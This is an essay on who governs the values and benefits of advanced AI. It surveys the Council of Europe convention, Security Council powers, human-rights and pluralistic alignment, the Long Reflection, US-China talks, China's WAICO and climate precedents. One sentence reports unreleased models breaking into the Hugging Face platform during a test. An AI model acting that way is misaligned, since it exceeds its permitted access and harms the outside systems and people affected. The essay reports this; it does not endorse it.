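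The exemptions are wide:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although its other human rights obligations continue.
- Research and development before release is exempt, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each state chooses how to deal with companies that are not acting for a public authority. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

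Because of the research exemption, the convention would not fully apply until a system was available. Companies shape a model's values mostly in training, before anyone outside can use it, and changing those values later might mean retraining part of the model.

A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention once it is in force. It may make recommendations on how to interpret the text, consider amendments, help states settle disputes amicably and hold public hearings. It cannot judge or fine companies. An amendment takes effect only if the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approves it and every party then accepts it.

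The Conference could invite the developer to a hearing, which the other bodies are not set up to do. It could also advise that a system used by governments must not discriminate or undermine elections. It would probably have to say that the convention permits either policy on support for elderly parents.

### What the Security Council could order

Only the Security Council could give an order binding on every UN member. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it would first have to find that an AI system threatened international peace. Article 41 would then allow it to impose measures short of force, such as interrupting trade. The order would go to states, so the developer's home government would have to enforce it through national law.

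The Council has stretched this power before. Resolution 1540, from 2004, was not a response to any particular conflict, but it requires all states to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace. The Council could plausibly treat dangerous AI the same way and require states to block models that help people make biological weapons.

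Such an order would put one value, a refusal to assist mass killing, into every compliant AI system. The Council could not lawfully go much further. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council's powers are broad but not unlimited, and the Council could not reasonably describe a matter such as Sweden's treatment of old people as a threat to peace.

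The Council has discussed AI since July 2023 but has not used these powers. At the first formal meeting, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. At the second formal meeting, in December 2024, Russia objected to Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. South Korea convened a debate in September 2025. Members have also met informally, including in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*.

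On 31 December 2025, four of the UN Security Council's 15 members (Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia) published a joint statement promising to keep following the subject of AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that they took no position on AI governance, and links their caution to disagreement among states about whether the Council should have any role in it.

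The meeting on 23 September 2026 was the Security Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired it, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks easier to obtain. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* made the same argument by asking whether algorithms that interact with each other might one day "trigger a war".

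The invited speakers mostly asked for help with safety. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and rapid reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to test the most capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, wanted a shared definition of an AI incident and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

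Altman did address values, saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The principle is hard to dispute, but it is unclear what it would require of OpenAI, since any model that governments consult about family law will have some default answer.

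The meeting ended without an international agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The speeches of three permanent members suggest why one on values would be so hard to reach:

- The United States said its main responsibility was to make sure that AI benefits "our citizens" and protects "their liberty and way of life", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for it, told other governments to legislate for their own people.
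- China called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and criticised major powers that seek a monopoly.
- Russia said that states should decide nationally how humans control AI, and that any dialogue should be among governments and work by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

Any of the three could veto a resolution. The American objection extends to values. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes the Trump administration's complaint, in its AI Action Plan, that international efforts often promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values".

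### Do human rights already supply the answer?

Perhaps the developer doesn't need a new authority because governments agreed on the relevant values long ago. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Iason Gabriel (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, propose human rights as values that people across cultures already recognise and that can guide AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on the right aims. A strong version of the argument, stronger than theirs, has four premises:

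1. Nearly all governments have accepted human rights.
2. Those rights apply to AI systems and the companies that make them.
3. Human rights law can settle conflicts between one right and another.
4. A system that respects human rights needs no further values.

A developer looking for common ground would struggle to find anything better than human rights, which governments have accepted more widely than any rival set of values. At a conference in Vienna in 1993, 171 states declared all human rights universal, but added that countries should bear their own histories, cultures and religions in mind. More than 170 states are parties to the main treaty on civil and political rights. But China signed that treaty and never ratified it, the United States did the same with its counterpart on economic and social rights, and Saudi Arabia has joined neither. Even among the parties, many violate the treaties.

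Human rights treaties bind companies only indirectly, by requiring states to protect people from abuse by private firms. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights say that companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, but the principles aren't binding. In practice, an AI developer's legal duties come from national law and vary by country.

Judges do resolve conflicts between rights, usually by asking whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose, but they reach different results. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the United States protects it as free speech, and there is no world court of human rights to choose between them. The European Court of Human Rights tends to avoid settling the kind of question that the developer is asking. When European states have no common view on a moral question, the court often gives each one a "margin of appreciation",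 or some freedom to decide for itself. In 2011 it relied on this margin when it allowed Italian state schools to keep crucifixes on classroom walls.

The last premise is false. Human rights set limits and give each person a minimum that others must respect, but many futures stay within those limits. People might use AI to cure diseases and otherwise live much as they do now, or hand nearly all work to machines and devote themselves to religion or art. They might settle other planets, or let the population shrink to a billion so that forests can recover. A society could choose any of these without torturing anyone, rigging an election or leaving the poor to starve. Human rights law gives little guidance on how to rank them, and even less on the interests of animals or how many people should exist.

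Defenders of human rights can reply that nobody needs to rank these futures. Rights protect people's freedom to live by their own convictions and take part in government, so Singapore and Sweden can each keep their own laws. I think this reply works whenever communities can choose differently and change their minds later. It doesn't cover choices that everyone has to share, such as whether to let AI systems claim the resources of other planets, and it is weaker when all the communities take advice from the same AI system.

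### Fair rules for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. He discusses three ways to look for them. The first is to look for agreement that already exists across cultures, with human rights as the main candidate. The second is to ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. The third is social choice, which combines people's views through voting or a similar method.

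Laura Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested the veil in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game where some players were better placed than others. Those who did not know their own position were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off player. This is decent evidence that the veil changes how people divide gains in a simple game. It would help less in deciding who should care for elderly parents, because someone who doesn't know whether she will be the parent or the child can still believe that families, or the state, should provide the care.

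Before people can vote on what values AI should serve, someone has to decide whose votes count. If every state has one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much influence as India, with more than 1.4 billion. India and China together would have about a third of the votes if every person had one. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, but Anthropic decided whom to ask and what to do with the result.

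The system could also avoid giving a single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that present a range of reasonable views, or that users can steer towards particular values. The developer could let Singapore's ministry steer the system one way and Sweden's another. This is probably the best practical answer to the question about parents. But someone would have to decide which views are reasonable and how far a government may steer the system, for instance when it wants advice that ignores a minority's beliefs. Steering by country also would not work for decisions that affect everyone.

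### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Some philosophers would postpone the largest of these decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then spend a long time considering what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. During this period, which he calls the Long Reflection, people could continue to cure diseases and govern themselves.

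William MacAskill supports a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He fears that AI could let one group entrench its values for a very long time, and he thinks every generation has held some moral views that later ones rightly rejected. If rulers in 1700 had owned AI systems that could enforce their values indefinitely, slavery might never have ended. He wants a world where many moral views survive and people can be persuaded by better arguments. He also acknowledges that, paradoxically, society may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

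The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). Holding everyone back from irreversible steps would require something like a world government, and he doubts that such a government would be wise or would ever end the wait. The objection is serious because people might be unable to take back the power to forbid irreversible choices. It is weaker against a temporary ban on a few specified steps. Centuries of discussion might also leave people disagreeing as much as before, although they could still learn which options are worth keeping open.

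No intergovernmental text on AI provides for such a reflection. UNESCO's rule on irreversible decisions comes fairly close, but it calls only for a human to make the final determination, which a single official could do quickly. In the Declaration on Future Generations, adopted alongside the Compact in 2024, states promise to consider the interests of people not yet born, but they create no process for working out which long-term aims AI should serve. Under Article 19 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, states must seek to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI, but the article sets no date for this and does not require anyone to wait for the result.

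The same organisation went further with genetics. Its 1997 convention on biomedicine, which binds about 30 states, calls for public debate on fundamental questions and prohibits interventions intended to change the genes that people pass on to their descendants. The ban holds while the debate continues, and states can amend it. This is a small, regional example of what Ord has in mind, and it works without a world government. An equivalent for AI would have to specify which steps to prohibit, and no government text has done so for long-term values.

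### Who decides in the meantime

Governments have authority over AI values within their own territory, and some already use it. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An order President Trump signed in July 2025 requires American federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Both governments have legal powers, named officials and a market that developers want to enter.

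No one has comparable authority on behalf of humanity. The Security Council can bind states, but only on peace and security. UNESCO addresses the values AI should serve but has no means of enforcement. The Council of Europe's convention will eventually bind some states to respect rights, but it does not specify which rights-respecting future they should prefer.

The developer would therefore get its firmest instructions from the governments of its largest markets, and from the US government if it were American. It could build different versions where those governments disagreed. The developer's staff would choose the values for countries too small to demand their own version, and for questions that no government had asked about.

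## Why have governments stopped at voluntary pledges, and are they right to?

Governments disagree about the global governance of AI, and a voluntary text is about the only thing they can all sign. The United States rejects such governance in principle, while most developing countries want more of it. China also wants more, partly through an organisation of its own. The EU and Britain have concentrated on keeping the UN's scientists independent. Few governments say they stopped at pledges to wait for better evidence.

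### What each side asks for

When the United States forced a vote on the Panel in February 2026, its delegate said she objected "with sovereignty in mind". According to the United Nations, she urged the organisation to return to its "core missions" of peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She did not want the UN to "regulate or stifle" technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

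The American argument is partly about democracy, because Americans can't vote out the General Assembly if they dislike its AI rules, as they can their own government. It is also partly about rivalry, because a country that expects to win a competition has little reason to let its competitors help write the rules. President Trump said in November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

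The Panel cannot regulate anyone, so the objection seems excessive unless it reflects a fear that a weak UN body will gain powers later. Some of the Panel's supporters hope it will.

The United States does cooperate on AI when it sets the terms. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by June 2026, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. They also report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke at the Dialogue in Geneva about adoption, economic growth and liberty, although Aneja and Gupta give the impression that the United States stayed away.

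The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, wants "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. Uruguay's delegate, who spoke for the bloc and China in February, did not say whether these frameworks should be treaties. Such inclusion would give Malawi a say in the rules rather than a share of the income. The bloc's members have a majority in the Assembly, so they can pass almost any recommendation they agree on, but few leading AI companies are based in their countries.

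The EU and 15 other countries called the Panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". Britain made a similar point about trust. In Geneva, the EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In these statements, neither the EU nor Britain asked for the Panel or the Dialogue to have power over companies. The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act, which may be why it looks to the UN mainly for shared evidence.

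China says that poor countries need capacity before governance can be fair. In October 2026, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that every country has a right to the basic means of developing AI independently and to suit its own conditions, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. Many governments seem to share this priority. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

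The United States and China both appeal to sovereignty. The United States means freedom from a global regulator, while China means that poorer countries should not have to depend on American technology. Both meanings are hard to reconcile with a body that chooses values for everyone.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity" (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

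By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it soon afterwards. The Russian business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian government's decree. It is safer to treat it as the date of the decree only, because the agreement needs three ratifications and there is no clear report of a third. WAICO may therefore not have legally existed at the end of November.

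WAICO's voting rules are firmer than those of the Dialogue. Two thirds of the members make a quorum, explains Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Members must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With all 38 founders as members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 could carry a decision. But WAICO can start work with three members, and two of them could then carry a decision. The earliest members might settle a good deal before most of the founders had ratified.

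WAICO would thus have a named holder of power and a decision rule, but the matters it would cover are modest. RCC, an organisation of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's aims include widening access to AI, but not sharing AI companies' profits or deciding what AI should ultimately pursue.

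No G7 or EU country signed in July. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* warns Western readers against dismissing WAICO as theatre, and argues that it can shape how the world uses AI even without any authority. That is plausible, because if hospitals in Laos and Pakistan adopt the same Chinese standards, their next systems will probably have to fit those standards too. Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more sceptical, and saw WAICO as closer to a public relations exercise than a set of clear commitments. Some thought that China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

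In an article before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

### What Washington and Beijing discuss with each other

The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power that the Panel counted, so a deal between them could matter more than a vote of the Assembly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments on AI. After a second summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It covers AI in general, for which Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence".

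The U.S.-China dialogue will cover the "risks and benefits" of AI, and the White House said the next meeting would take place by November. The two governments also planned a direct channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

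Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a November speech that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In his published remarks, Xi said more generally that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation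 on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

These were talks between leaders. The White House's deadline for a session of the dialogue itself was the end of November, but there seems to be no public report of one by then. The leaders expected to meet again at the December G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

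The talks address values only narrowly. Requiring a general to approve every strike that an AI system recommends keeps a person responsible, but the general can still approve a massacre. Neither government has mentioned sharing income from AI, and they were quarrelling over American limits on chip exports in the same week. Still, the talks cover military AI, which the Assembly excluded from the UN bodies' remit, and the two governments can change their own conduct without persuading the other 191 UN members.

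### The case for restraint

There is a respectable argument for weak bodies, though no government has set it out in quite this form:

1. Nobody knows enough about advanced AI to write good rules for it yet.
2. A powerful body created now might fix the wrong values, or a few governments or companies might capture it.
3. The states that matter most would not join it.
4. Weak bodies can begin at once and gain strength as evidence and trust grow.

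The conclusion is that governments should begin with panels and forums and leave the harder decisions until later.

The first premise is largely true, since the economic forecasts in the Panel's report vary widely. But governments can write a rule, such as the Windfall Clause, that adjusts to the size of the gains without knowing it in advance. Values are harder to write rules for, because there is no amount to measure later and people may change their minds about what they want measured. For that reason, supporters of a Long Reflection would wait.

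MacAskill's worry about entrenched values supports the second premise, and the fear of capture is also reasonable. The International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in July 2026, includes executives of Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft as well as heads of state. It is only a forum, but a body with power over AI would attract the same people and give them much more to gain. Yet governments don't avoid capture by declining to create such a body, because companies already choose most of the values in their models.

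The third premise is too broad. Many governments will accept an organisation that can outvote them. Thirty-eight states have signed up to WAICO, where a two-thirds vote can override a minority. But the leading states have refused a body with power over their own companies. More research by the Panel is unlikely to change the American position, because an objection based on sovereignty does not depend on evidence, though a different president might change it.

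### How the climate bodies grew

The fourth premise is the easiest to test, because governments have tried this approach before. They set up the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, in 1988 with no power except to assess research. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the last column of the table counts the same number of years from 2025, when the Assembly created the AI Panel.

| Step on climate change | Year | Equivalent year for AI |
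|---|---|---|
| Governments set up the IPCC | 1988 | 2025 |
| First IPCC report | 1990 | 2027 |
| States adopt the UN climate convention, which has no binding limits on emissions | 1992 | 2029 |
| States adopt the Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits for rich countries | 1997 | 2034 |
| The Kyoto Protocol enters into force | 2005 | 2042 |
| States adopt the Paris Agreement, under which each chooses its own target | 2015 | 2052 |

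The early part of this record supports the optimists. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations within months of the IPCC's first report, and states had a treaty less than two years later. But the IPCC gained no power and still only assesses research, while governments negotiated the binding rules separately. If AI followed the same path, the Panel would help bring about a treaty but would not make the rules itself.

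The later record is much less encouraging. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and in January 2026 Trump ordered its withdrawal from both the IPCC and the climate convention. The world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. They might well have risen further without the treaties, and projections of warming this century have fallen since 2015. Even so, the first binding limits came 17 years after the IPCC was founded, which is a long time to wait for rules on AI, a technology that changes every few months.

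Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries and help choose the questions it examines, which gives it an advantage the AI Panel lacks. Oweke warns that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments can become irrelevant to policy. Closer involvement also has a drawback, since he notes that approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

The ozone treaties are a better precedent for rapid growth, because a weak agreement gained binding limits and a way to share costs within about five years. In March 1985 states adopted a convention that set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and these took effect in January 1989. In 1990 they agreed on a fund to help developing countries with the cost of complying, and it has since provided more than $4 billion.

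Few companies made these chemicals, and substitutes were on the way. The protocol also required members to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. AI is similar in that a handful of companies build the most capable models and the chips they need. But the chemical companies could sell the substitutes, whereas an AI company that gave up a share of its profits would have no new product to make up for the loss. Trade restrictions would also need the support of the United States and its allies, because they control much of the supply of advanced chips.

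### The case against waiting

Critics of stopping at voluntary pledges argue that delay weakens the bargaining position of most countries. A few companies and two states may hold decisive capabilities before any forum considers how to share the benefits, and they will then have less reason to share, as with mining on the Moon.

Suppose ten countries expect that one of them will own an AI system that earns trillions of dollars, but none knows which. Each has some reason to agree, as insurance, that the winner will give a tenth of the profits to the others. Once one country has won, it no longer needs the insurance, and the other nine can only ask it to share. The actual bargain over AI is already harder, because everyone can see that the likely winners are American or Chinese. But neither the United States nor China knows whether it will come first or how large the prize will be, so both still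 have something to insure against.

Pledges are also weak when nobody is responsible for them. When the Seoul plan for safety thresholds lapsed, no official had to explain why. If a minister had been due to report to parliament on a fixed day, someone would at least have noticed the lapse.

The argument about bargaining can be taken too far, because a powerful state may refuse to share income and still want agreements that keep it safe. The United States and China began their dialogue only as AI grew more capable, since each has reason to fear the other's accidents. This suggests that waiting need not prevent cooperation on safety, but it offers little hope for sharing benefits, because the United States does not need Malawi's agreement to protect itself from Chinese AI agents.

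### How much time is there?

Two weeks after the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, Mishra and Manger (2025) wrote in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the wait until the first full Dialogue in 2026 was "an eternity in AI timelines". Manger was writing in a personal capacity, but she works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, so this impatience exists inside governments too.

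The Panel's first report supports them to some extent. As Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lag behind. The second Dialogue, in May 2027, will come about 20 months after the two bodies were created. At those rates, the tasks would become 7 to 32 times as large in that time. The trend could slow, and the ability to handle longer software tasks is not the same as power over an economy. But a forum that meets for two days a year will keep finding that its information is out of date.

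Events in 2026 also showed that an AI model's dangerous abilities can have effects outside a company before the company sells it. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. The UN bodies had no procedure for reporting such an incident. The American suspension of Anthropic's models that summer showed the power a government can have over access to AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories of Pax Silica, a group led by the United States, now want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models.

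Other forecasters expect slower change. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI in 2030. On average they gave a 23 per cent chance of very rapid progress, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in weeks, and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, in which AI would be a useful assistant. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even impressive inventions take decades to change an economy, because organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factories, for instance, took decades to gain much from electric motors. Both forecasts were made before the events of 2026, which might have changed some of the experts' minds, but the argument about organisations doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

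Governments don't need to settle the dispute about timing before they write a rule for sharing profits. Waiting could do serious harm to countries that aren't leading in AI if the faster forecasts are right. If the slower ones are right, governments can wait without much harm, but a rule like the Windfall Clause would also cost companies very little. Governments seem wrong to have stopped at pledges on profit sharing, and their best excuse is that Washington would have refused anything stronger.

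Governments have a better case for stopping at voluntary pledges on values. 193 governments should not write permanent moral principles for machines by 2027. But waiting makes sense only if the choice stays open, and governments have not agreed on even a temporary ban like the one in the biomedicine convention. Such a ban would require some authority, but far less than choosing the values would.

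### What scholars would build

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares four kinds of body: a scientific commission, similar to the Panel that the UN later created; a governance organisation that sets safety standards and might check compliance; a partnership that spreads access to advanced AI; and a joint laboratory for safety research. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the Panel, co-wrote the paper.

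The governance organisation is the closest to a nuclear agency. Inspectors might visit a data centre, check records of large training runs and report violations to other governments. The Advisory Body considered such an agency in 2024 and did not recommend it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests that an international organisation certify whole countries instead of individual companies, and that members refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that fail. A state that ignored the standards would then lose customers, as in civil aviation.

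The access partnership resembles Gavi, the alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines. It could acquire or develop AI systems and supply them to countries that can't afford them.

More ambitious designs would put the leading AI systems under shared control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023) proposes one international laboratory to build the most advanced AI, while its members ban such work everywhere else. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) draws on the precedent of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it gave up some control in return for international support.

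| Design | Authority over long-term AI values | Authority over benefit distribution | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | None | None | It can only inform those who decide |
| Governance organisation on the nuclear model | Over safety limits, not over aims | None, unless members add a bargain on benefits | Computing is harder to track than uranium, and the leading states may refuse inspection |
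| Certification of countries | Over safety standards | None | It fails if large markets keep trading with countries that do not comply |
| Partnership for access | Over the systems it supplies | Over access, but not over profits | It may spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| Joint safety laboratory | None | None | Companies may not share their models, and it may draw safety researchers away from them |
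| Single laboratory with a ban elsewhere | Yes, over what it builds | Yes, if its founders give it a sharing rule | It concentrates enormous power, and someone must enforce the ban |
| Joint project on the Intelsat model | Yes, through its members' votes | Among its members | Countries that cannot invest have little say and earn little |

Only the last two designs would give a body clear authority over both questions, and that authority would come from owning the AI systems. Ownership also makes these designs the hardest to start, because companies already own the leading models and the United States would have to give up part of a lead it hopes to keep.

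The Intelsat model is probably easier to accept, because it gives the strongest country the most votes. Votes followed investment, so the United States began with about 61 per cent, and its share fell as other countries invested more. But an arrangement that attracts the United States in this way gives Malawi very little. Intelsat also left public hands in 2001, when its members turned it into a private company.
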